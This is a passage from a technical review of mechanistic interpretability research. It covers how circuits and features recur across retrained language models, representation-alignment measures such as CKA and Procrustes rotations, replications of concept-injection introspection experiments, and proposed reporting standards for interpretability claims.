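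Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested how much different edges contribute to accuracy. Using only the edges found in all five conditions, the universal core, Pythia-1.4b was right on just 12% of prompts. Adding the edges they call band-specific raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition those edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was at least 81% in every model. In Pythia-1.4b, adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only about one point.

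The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in just one condition, but the edges it added to the universal core were probably all the remaining edges in the circuit. In all five models, the core's accuracy plus the gain from the added edges equals the accuracy of the complete circuit (12% + 75.6 points = 88% in Pythia-1.4b). The paper also reports that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing once the more widely shared edges are in place. If the added edges were the rest of the circuit, the experiment shows again that whole circuits transfer, but not that the edges unique to one condition are useful in the others.

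In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Many of the edges that differ between circuits are therefore probably unnecessary. But the model must have substitutes for some useful edges, because an edge found in only three conditions is missing from the circuits of the other two, which work without it.

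Circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rare words. Circuits found on rare words averaged about 83% on their own band, so the difficulty of rare words explains only part of the drop. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits had about a fifth more edges. A smaller circuit could be a less complete version of the same algorithm, which would fit the hopeful reading, but it would not be interchangeable with the larger one.

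In another test, they copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the donor's target at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They measured this at the layer where copying worked best, which was near the end of most models (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b, for example). By then, the model has probably already computed the answer. The test therefore shows that models store the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it gives little evidence about whether they compute it in the same way. Predictions for rare words did settle in later layers than predictions for common ones.

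A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, again with common and rare nouns. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and they transferred well between them. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage on the band where the circuit was found, and that advantage was just 1.9 percentage points.

### How the test can hide missing edges

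A circuit's accuracy depends heavily on which connections stay open during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a part's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, and A feeds both B and C, but the search selected only its edge to B. Edge-level evaluation blocks the edge from A to C, while source-level evaluation leaves it open.

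For the universal core, source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in Pythia-70m and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4b. The 12% core of Pythia-1.4b would look almost perfect in a source-level test because that test restores the edges the core lacks.

Two circuits with the same source parts are the same network under source-level evaluation, so they must get the same score even if they share few edges. Their agreement comes only from the coarseness of the evaluation. A high source-level score can support the claim that these parts are enough to do the task, provided random circuits of the same size score much lower, but it cannot support a claim about how the parts are connected.

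### A control with two known methods

To check that their test could detect poor transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case where transfer should fail. They trained ten four-layer transformers on a task where the first token of the prompt indicated which of two rules to use. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

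Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The same circuit search on these six models found that circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and adding one rule's edges to the shared core did not help with the other rule.

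The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different types of layer, but this is an easy case. Two ways of copying a word could differ much less than copying differs from a table lookup, and both would give the same answer on every prompt in the main experiment.

### Do circuits fail on the same prompts?

Mahale concludes that the IOI circuits in the multiverse study are functionally uncorrelated, and that the conflicting claims about them do not describe one mechanism in different words. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong 60.3% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, which means they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

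What agreement between circuits shows about their methods depends on how accurate the circuits are. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes, and agreement rose with it from 52% to 92%. At 95% accuracy, two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of prompts, nearly all of them prompts that both get right. A low kappa at this accuracy therefore shows that the circuits' few errors are unrelated, but not that the circuits use different methods on the prompts they both solve.

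The errors may not reflect how GPT-2 small works. The full model ranks the right name first on more than 99% of IOI prompts, so if Mahale scored answers the same way, most of a 95% accurate circuit's errors come from ablating the rest of the model. Two circuits could run the same algorithm and still fail on different prompts because each is missing different supporting edges. Two different algorithms could also fail on the same hard prompts and have a high kappa.

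At the other end of the range, some circuits probably didn't do the task. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of this size agreed on about 52% of prompts. An accuracy near 51% is about what guessing would give, if a prompt counts as correct when the right name scores higher than the wrong one. Such circuits could still be included in the study because one of its metrics, comprehensiveness, requires only that removing the circuit harms the model. A low kappa between circuits that are guessing isn't evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms.

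The seed in Mahale's study selects the prompts, but Mahale does not state whether paired verdicts came from the same prompts. If the analysis matched verdicts by their position in the list, it would have compared circuits with different seeds on different prompts, and their errors would be unrelated even if the circuits were identical.

Results from the copying task make this a serious possibility. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose agreement measures Mahale reused, compared the errors of different circuits and found a kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. We would expect the reverse, since circuits from the same band were found on more similar prompts. But circuits from the same band came from different samples, each with its own test prompts, while circuits from different bands could share a test set. Testing the circuits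 on different prompts would explain the near-zero values.

The same explanation could account for the size of Mahale's kappa. With five seeds and two wordings, about a tenth of pairs would share both seed and wording. If kappa were 0.15 for those pairs and zero for the rest, the average would be 0.015. The match with Mahale's figure may be a coincidence, but rerunning all the circuits on one fixed set of prompts would settle the question with little work.

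Mahale's result therefore doesn't refute the hopeful reading, but the copying results don't establish it for IOI. The circuits in the multiverse study varied far more in size, estimator and ablation method than those in the copying study. Before testing whether the multiverse study's circuits run the same algorithm, an analyst would need to discard those that don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

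### Two explanations of one small network

Analysts can also disagree about the algorithm even when they study the same kind of network and have all its weights. The best-known case is small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, and the main example is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network has one hidden layer, receives two reorderings, and must output the result of doing one after the other.

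Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network converts each reordering x into a matrix ρ(x), chosen so that multiplying two matrices combines the reorderings they represent: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). It then scores each candidate answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when z = xy, because xyz⁻¹ then leaves everything in place.

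*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) instead described a process of elimination. Each neuron is tuned to a set of reorderings called a coset, such as the 24 that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the correct answer is in the set. Otherwise, the neuron can activate and favour answers outside the set. Many such neurons together single out one answer.

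Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the properties behind both accounts in every network they examined. In their explanation, the matrices permute a small set of vectors. The most common circuit for S₅ has five such vectors and at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The input weights of a neuron built this way must be a combination of the entries of one type of matrix, as the first team had observed, and constant on cosets, as the second had. The original accounts are better understood as incomplete descriptions of one mechanism than as contradictory, which is how Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present them in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*.

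Wu and colleagues then tested how much each explanation accounts for by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running all 14,400 input pairs. A vague or wrong explanation leaves too much uncertain to guarantee anything. Across 100 networks trained from different random starts, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for about half.

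On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks departed from the new explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Some of these networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. The looser properties recurred in every network, but the detailed mechanism held in only about half. Because the detailed mechanism implies the looser properties, it could not have recurred more often than they did.

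Ordinary ablation-style experiments had not resolved the dispute. Stander and colleagues ran a series of interventions to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset method. An intervention supports one algorithm over another only if the two predict different outcomes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the program's failure to produce a guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have made overly cautious assumptions.

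A similar dispute about modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) ended in a broader unification. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the earlier, apparently incompatible accounts are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and that this algorithm appears in networks of different designs and depths. If so, whether those networks use one algorithm or several depends on the level of description. The unification is informative only insofar as it rules out other ways of adding.

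Even the details can recur if we count them across a whole layer. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron in a network trained on addition modulo 15 learned a single frequency, and the 1,024 neurons were spread almost evenly across all the available frequencies. A retrained network of that width should therefore contain every frequency, although nobody could predict which one a given neuron will learn.

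### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, so we have to test them on prompts where their answers would differ. In the copying task, a model could find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word and copy the word after it. It could also find where all five words occurred in sequence and copy the word after those. No other words repeat within a prompt, so both methods always give the target. A circuit for one method would therefore transfer perfectly to prompts solved by the other.

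An analyst could separate the single-word method from the five-word method by repeating the fifth word among the ten unrelated words, followed by a new word. The single-word method would then have two possible answers, while the five-word method would still favour the target. The circuits' answers should shift by about the same amount if they all run one algorithm, and should fall into groups if they run several. The circuits would have to be similar in size and accuracy, and all be run at edge level on the same prompts with the same ablation, because otherwise damage from the test could look like a difference in method.

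Another test is to swap intermediate signals between circuits. In IOI, an analyst could take the signal that marks the repeated name from one circuit's run and insert it at the corresponding point in another's. If both circuits use the same algorithm and store the signal in the same form, the second circuit should avoid whichever name the signal marks. If inserting the signal has no effect, the circuits may use different algorithms, or they may encode the same information differently. Before concluding that the algorithms differ, the analyst would need to check whether a simple map, fixed in advance, can translate one encoding into the other.

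These tests compare algorithms, but they don't show whether the model has alternative routes or the search kept unnecessary edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that finding out would require ablating several circuits. Removing any one of their 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5%, but each removal also took out the core that all the circuits share. A better test would remove only the edges in circuit A but not B, then only those in B but not A, and then both sets. If the model can still copy after either removal alone but not after both, it has two routes that can replace each other. If it can still copy after both, neither set was necessary.

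A harder positive control would show whether these tests are sensitive enough. Researchers could train some small transformers to copy by matching one word and others by matching five, then check whether the tests distinguish the two groups.

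## What recurs at the level of the whole model?

Two retrained models could divide a job differently among their heads and still reach the same internal state, because the residual stream holds only the sum of what the heads add. To check this, researchers have to compare the streams using a measure that ignores rotation, or first fit a rotation that lines them up, because each model's coordinates are arbitrary.

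### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs, after subtracting the average row. The matrix K = XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of rows, which is high for inputs that the model represents similarly. CKA is the cosine between the two models' matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers:

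CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

Rotating a model's activations X by Q leaves XXᵀ unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A CKA of 1 means one model's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's.

The score is not zero for unrelated models. Shi and colleagues give its average when someone shuffles the inputs of one model:

CKA_chance = √(D_A D_B) / (n − 1),

where D is roughly the number of directions over which a model's activations spread. With 100 inputs, the chance level is 0.20 if both models use 20 directions and 0.51 if they use 50. With 1,000 inputs and 20 directions, it falls to 0.02. A debiased version of CKA averages zero for shuffled inputs.

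### The residual stream and the heads that feed it

Bali and colleagues, who found the poorest head matches in the middle layers, also compared the residual streams of their retrained models. They ran an anchor model and another retrained model on 100 prompts and computed the CKA between the two streams at each layer, just after the attention output is added. Across architectures, the stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Replacing Adam with AdamW made many heads more stable but had no major effect on the stream.

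This comparison is between CKA and the cosine between attention maps, which have different chance levels, and the study reports neither level. The chance level for the stream could be high. Bali and colleagues used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that shrinks as two inputs get further apart. If all 100 prompts were equally far apart in both models, every pair of different prompts would have the same similarity, and CKA would be 1 even if someone shuffled the prompts in one model. Real prompts are less evenly spaced, but the closer they are to evenly spaced, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the models are similar.

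The streams also have something in common before training, since both models read the same words and the stream carries each word's original vector upwards. A fairer test would apply CKA to the outputs of single heads as well as to the stream, with shuffled prompts and untrained models as baselines for both. The stream would plausibly still score higher, because differences in how heads share a job cancel when their outputs are added, but the published comparison doesn't establish this.

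Shi and colleagues provide firmer evidence that retrained language models share an overall arrangement of inputs. For four pairs of Pythia-410M models with different model seeds, they measured how many of each input's 10 nearest neighbours the two models had in common, using sets of 256 to 16,384 inputs. For unrelated models, this overlap is inversely proportional to the size of the set, so it would drop 64-fold from the smallest set to the largest. For the Pythia pairs, the median trend was a drop of only about 4%. Retrained models therefore share very close neighbours as well as broad groupings.

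### Fitting one rotation

CKA says how well a rotation could line two models up, but it doesn't supply the rotation. The orthogonal Procrustes fit does. Let A and B hold two models' activations on the same tokens, again with the average row removed. The fit finds the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that makes ‖AR − B‖ as small as possible. Since R preserves length,

‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB),

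and only the last term depends on R. A standard decomposition, AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, gives the best choice, R = UVᵀ. If B is a copy of A turned by 90 degrees, the fit returns that turn and leaves no error. If B is also stretched along one axis, no rotation can remove all the error.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann applied this to nine Pythia-70m models that differ in their model seed. An SAE trained on one seed failed on the others, with explained variance ranging from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. A negative value means the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation every time. After a single fitted rotation, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

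The basis also changes during training. At layer 3 of one model, an SAE transferred between an early checkpoint and the final one scored −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The evidence comes from only that layer of that model, and McCann treats it as the least certain of the results.

High explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because any data with the same overall spread as the SAE's training activations can score well. McCann ran the same tests on a tiny transformer trained to check brackets. The SAE explained 0.976 to 0.990 of the variance in rotated activations from other seeds, but it also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as its training activations.

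A more demanding test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers part of the correspondence between features, but far from all of it.

The parts of the bracket-checking models matched less well than their overall activations. McCann aligned the weights of two models as closely as possible, then used the effects of ablating ten components in one to predict the effects in the other. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models computed nearly the same function.

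McCann also built three steering vectors on one Pythia seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to the other seeds without rotating them. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure used, KL divergence, shows only how far predictions move, not whether the effect reversed. A random rotation would also leave a vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, not opposite to it. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's post about the study, predicts that rotating the vectors first would help, but neither the post nor the paper reports a test.

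### Dictionary directions that match too well

McCann found average best-match cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between features in SAEs from different models, with no rotation applied. This is hard to reconcile with McCann's other results. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix (no rotation) was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would average about 32.00. A feature's direction in one model should then not predict its direction in another, and with 4,096 features per SAE, the best match by chance would have a cosine of roughly 0.18.

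Even SAEs trained on the same model usually agree less closely than that. Gerasimov and colleagues found no match above 0.7 for about a quarter of the features in such SAEs.

McCann explains the puzzle by saying that the decoder directions align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. This explanation is incomplete, because the decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates. If those coordinates rotate, the decoder directions should rotate with them.

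A simpler possibility is that all the SAEs had the same tool seed. They would then have started from identical random directions, and if training moved those directions only a little, the SAEs would still match each other, whichever models they were trained on. McCann does not state in the paper how the SAEs were seeded, so this is a conjecture. It is plausible partly because the Pythia SAEs were trained on activations from only 65,536 token positions, whereas the smallest training set in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had 5 million. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while most of its directions are still near their starting points.

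McCann has released the code, so the conjecture would be easy to check. One could retrain the SAEs with different tool seeds, or apply the fitted rotation to one dictionary before matching it to the other. If the features recur up to a rotation, the cosines should be near 0.18 before the rotation and high after it. If the match gets worse, the original agreement probably came from the shared start.

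The evidence that the rotations are uniformly random is also incomplete. The squared distance from the identity equals 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions, so it is close to 2d for any rotation whose diagonal sums to about zero. McCann also found that the eigenvalues had the distribution expected of random rotations, but a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place would pass both tests. McCann separately ruled out that the fitted matrices are close to a reordering of coordinates, but they could still have other kinds of structure.

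### Mapping features between different models

Peer-reviewed work supports the general idea that features map between models, but not the specific claim about rotations. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can stretch and shear as well as rotate. They ran the early layers of the smaller model, applied the map to the output, and fed the result into the later layers of the larger model. The table gives the prediction error on ordinary text, where lower is better.

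| Models joined | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The joined GPT-2 predicted text about as well as the smaller model does alone. The other two joined models did worse than either of the models they were made from. The map evidently preserves much of the information, but the later layers of the larger model can't use its output as well as their usual inputs.

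SAEs transferred this way were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, and in Gemma they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. They were more useful as starting points, cutting the computation needed to train a good SAE by 30% to 50%. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. Chen and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same data, so their study does not test McCann's account of what happens when only the model seed changes.

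In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a rotation is enough to map one model's word directions onto another's. A word's direction is the one that, at a given layer, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words from one model to the other. They did this for 56 pairings of models from different families, which differ more than models trained from different seeds.

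Steering a model towards one word also shifts others. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". When a direction was rotated from one model into another, its effects on 2,499 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers, and 0.72 in late layers, with the effects of the receiving model's own direction. The best linear map of any kind reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high. Fits on shuffled words achieved nothing. Rotated steering directions can therefore work between independently trained models, as McCann predicted, at least when they are tied to single words.

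Some of this agreement comes from the models' output matrices, which already place related words near one another. A linear map fitted on those matrices alone reached 0.68. Murphy and Brostow used debiased CKA to separate the matrices' contribution from that of the layers. Across families, the late-layer word directions had a CKA of 0.78. The output matrices alone gave 0.64, and models with their layers reset to random weights gave 0.57. Only the difference between 0.57 and 0.78 reflects what the layers learned. The residual-stream comparison between retrained models lacks such a control.

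A map between models can also be useful even when its numerical fit is poor. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models trained separately on different languages. At layer 8, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. But about 70% of that error lay outside the 50 directions in which the target activations varied most, and more flexible maps did no better at retrieval. The paper infers that the error has little effect on function. However, a direction with little variance can still affect what a model does, so the inference would be better supported if ablating those directions had little effect.

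### Do all models converge?

These studies belong to a longer debate about whether capable models come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, including text and images, approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Their main evidence was that larger language models share more nearest neighbours with vision models on the same captioned images.

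Gröger and colleagues proposed the first major revision after finding that correcting for chance removes much of the trend in CKA but leaves the trend in shared neighbours. They suggested that models converge only on local relationships, meaning which inputs are near which, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Distances did not converge in their analysis, even between close neighbours.

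Koepke and colleagues then questioned the neighbour evidence as well, because the overlap between vision and language models collapsed on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues reproduced the collapse: the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the 10 nearest neighbours among 16,384 images are much closer than the 10 nearest among 256, so the larger set tests agreement at a finer scale. When they increased the number of neighbours in step with the number of images, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Vision and language models apparently agree about broad neighbourhoods and much less about near-duplicates, unlike the retrained Pythia pairs.

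*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share global as well as local structure. It compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. Alignment fell, and larger vision models lost much of their advantage, when models had to agree more closely on how similar two linked inputs are. But even at a tolerance of 0.0001, 123 of 204 pairs of models still agreed more than chance. Shi and colleagues doubt that this is evidence of global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links two models' trees shared.

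In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by ordering the possible claims from strong to weak. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order must share their nearest neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. As with heads and layers, the weaker claim must therefore hold at least as often as the stronger one. The original hypothesis concerns all distances, but the evidence for it concerned only neighbours.

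Data preparation can matter as much as the choice of claim. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With clipping, alignment with vision models at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family increased with model size (rank correlation of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours). Shi and colleagues found correlations of −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping, which would lead a reader to the opposite conclusion about convergence in the same models.

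Training can also determine whether distances between internal representations recur. If a network multiplies its internal representation h by a final matrix W, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ gives the same outputs for any invertible V, including one that stretches some directions. More data therefore cannot determine which V a network ends up with. Shi and colleagues retrained a small linear network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and found that none of 48 pairs of networks closely matched in distances or neighbours at any finite amount of training data. With weight decay, pairs reliably matched from 4,096 examples upwards.

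With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of larger image classifiers agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 still shared neighbours, which the researchers had not predicted. The claim about neighbours was therefore more robust than the claim about distances in these image networks, though none of them is a language model.

### An ability that did not carry over

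Some claims about the whole model also concern its abilities. In 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models can sometimes detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey added a direction for a concept to the model's residual stream and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something, named the concept, did so before its own words could reveal the concept, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not succeed.

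An independent researcher tried to reproduce this on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models with post-training. The researcher tested two of Lindsey's concepts ("love" and "all caps") at five strengths and in two prompt formats, injecting them about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones produced nonsense in which the model named the concept. Other layers and a finer range of strengths gave the same result.

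Each combination of settings had 20 trials. If the true success rate for any one combination were 20%, there would be no successes only about 1% of the time, so a Claude-like result at those settings is unlikely. With a true rate of 5%, there would be no successes more than a third of the time.

The researcher tentatively suggests that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training, and perhaps on the assistant character it creates, as well as on scale. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Opus, so scale alone could still explain the difference. The explanation could also be more mundane, because the researcher ran a compressed version of Llama with less precise numbers, used different injection software, and tested only two concepts.

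Other replications suggest that part of the ability is more widespread. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the injected concept. Another group found signs of detection in small shifts in the probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers. These signs peaked in layers 60 to 62 and faded before the output, but such shifts might only reflect a general tendency to answer yes. Macar and colleagues found some features that carry evidence of the injection and others that stop the model from reporting it. Suppressing the latter improved detection.

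The claim that models detect a disturbance has therefore held up in more models than the claim that they also name it correctly. Both claims are about the whole model, so the size of the unit can't explain the difference. The second claim is stronger, and nobody has yet tested whether suppressing the blocking features would make it true of Llama.

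## Should papers state the level at which a claim is expected to hold?

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines reviewing a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is no reason to expect the same head numbers in a retrained model, so the paper's literal conclusion applies to one set of weights. The intended claim may be broader, for instance that every small Pythia model has such heads, or that they form in the upper half of the network. Readers can't tell which claim is intended, so they don't know what result would count as a failed replication.

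Several groups want authors to report more. Some propose a minimum score for stability, and others ask authors to say exactly what their evidence supports.

### Pass marks for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and reporting how much the circuits and their errors vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8, and adding a caveat about its structure otherwise. They also recommend that authors justify their settings, disclose whether the mechanism appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, for example, the overlap between circuits varied most when they corrupted prompts with noise of amplitude 0.2.

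If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges. Two circuits of 20 edges would have to share at least 18. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small share about 16, which is about two too few. Randomly drawn sets also pass if they contain most of the available parts, so papers should report the overlap expected by chance alongside the pass mark. The pass mark also tests only for variation between samples of prompts, so an estimator that makes the same error on every sample would score well.

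Mahale proposes a criterion that covers more of the analyst's choices. The author first lists the analyses that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes a fixed rule that turns any circuit into a claim. The rule can't be a language model, whose own variation would mix with the variation between circuits. The author then runs all the analyses and computes the modal share π\*, the fraction that yield the most common claim. The claim is "filable" (fit for regulatory documentation) at tolerance α if

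π\* ≥ 1 − α.

The author also reports the flip rate, how many analyses produced no claim under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure. A regulator would not have to decide which analysis is right.

Mahale set three tolerances in advance, requiring modal shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The main claim about IOI in GPT-2 small, which gives a layer band and a circuit size, had a modal share of 0.411. A two-category claim written for people affected by an AI system's decisions came closest to passing, at 0.729.

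The loosest tolerance, 0.20, allows two analysts to disagree in 32% to 36% of cases. If 80% of analyses yield one claim, both analysts will get it 64% of the time, and they will both get the same other claim at most 4% of the time. Mahale defines an audit as two auditors reaching the same conclusion, and preregistered a flip rate of 0.20 as the threshold for instability. A tolerance of 0.10 fits that standard better because it limits disagreement to 19%.

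The criterion doesn't require a chance level either, although Mahale's study measured one. In that study, circuits with 5,000 or more edges always yielded the same claim, whether they were real or random. An author who declared only analyses that produce circuits this large would therefore pass at any tolerance.

The modal share also depends on how many variants of each method the author lists. Suppose one metric always points to early layers and another to late layers. Listing five variants of the first and one of the second gives a modal share of 0.83, while listing equal numbers of each gives 0.50.

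### What the EU AI Act asks for

Mahale ties the criterion to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. Annex IV lists what it must contain. In the European Commission's online text, point 2(b) requires the system's design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and assumptions, and what the system optimises for. Point 2(e), which Mahale also quotes, requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

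None of these provisions mentions circuits or requires two analysts to produce the same explanation. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic through its architecture, objective and data, without mechanistic interpretability. *Annex IV* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires its contents only "as applicable" to the system. Mahale's criterion is therefore a proposal for judging circuit evidence if a provider chooses to submit it, not a legal test. The concern is then serious, because a regulator could not rely on a claim about early layers if an equally defensible analysis pointed to late layers.

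There is time to develop a standard. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Saying what the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask authors to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in the logit difference when one head is patched. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. For example, if several SAE dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations equally well,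 good reconstruction doesn't show which is right.

They also distinguish evidence of association, evidence from interventions, and counterfactual evidence about what would have happened on one particular prompt. Patching can show that a set of heads affects the output, but calling the set "the circuit" suggests that there is no other. Their checklist has seven items:

1. The quantity measured
2. The kind of evidence the method provides
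3. The kind of evidence the claim requires
4. Whether the two match
5. The alternatives that remain open
6. What the robustness tests varied
7. What the claim applies to, and where it stops

The last two items are the closest to a request for the level at which a claim should hold, but they don't include the size of the unit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows a practice from econometrics, where papers state the assumptions under which their data would reveal a causal effect. It argues that an abstract should say whether the claim is causal and name the strategy behind it. The main text should number the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

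For the IOI circuit, they list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The discovery of backup name movers is directly relevant to the second assumption, and a numbered list of assumptions would have put that finding next to the claim it qualifies.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Two human coders also found none in a larger set of 30, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from ten hand-picked papers and one coder. The two coders also counted the papers that used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and found 19 or 26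 of the 30, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% used language that could suggest stronger evidence than the method provides. Claude Opus 4.5 first coded the claims, with human oversight. When seven language models repeated the coding from fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit measures how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

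The audit's codebook treats the common word "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the accompanying checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author could follow the checklist and still fail the audit, so it is safer to state what result would show the claim to be false.

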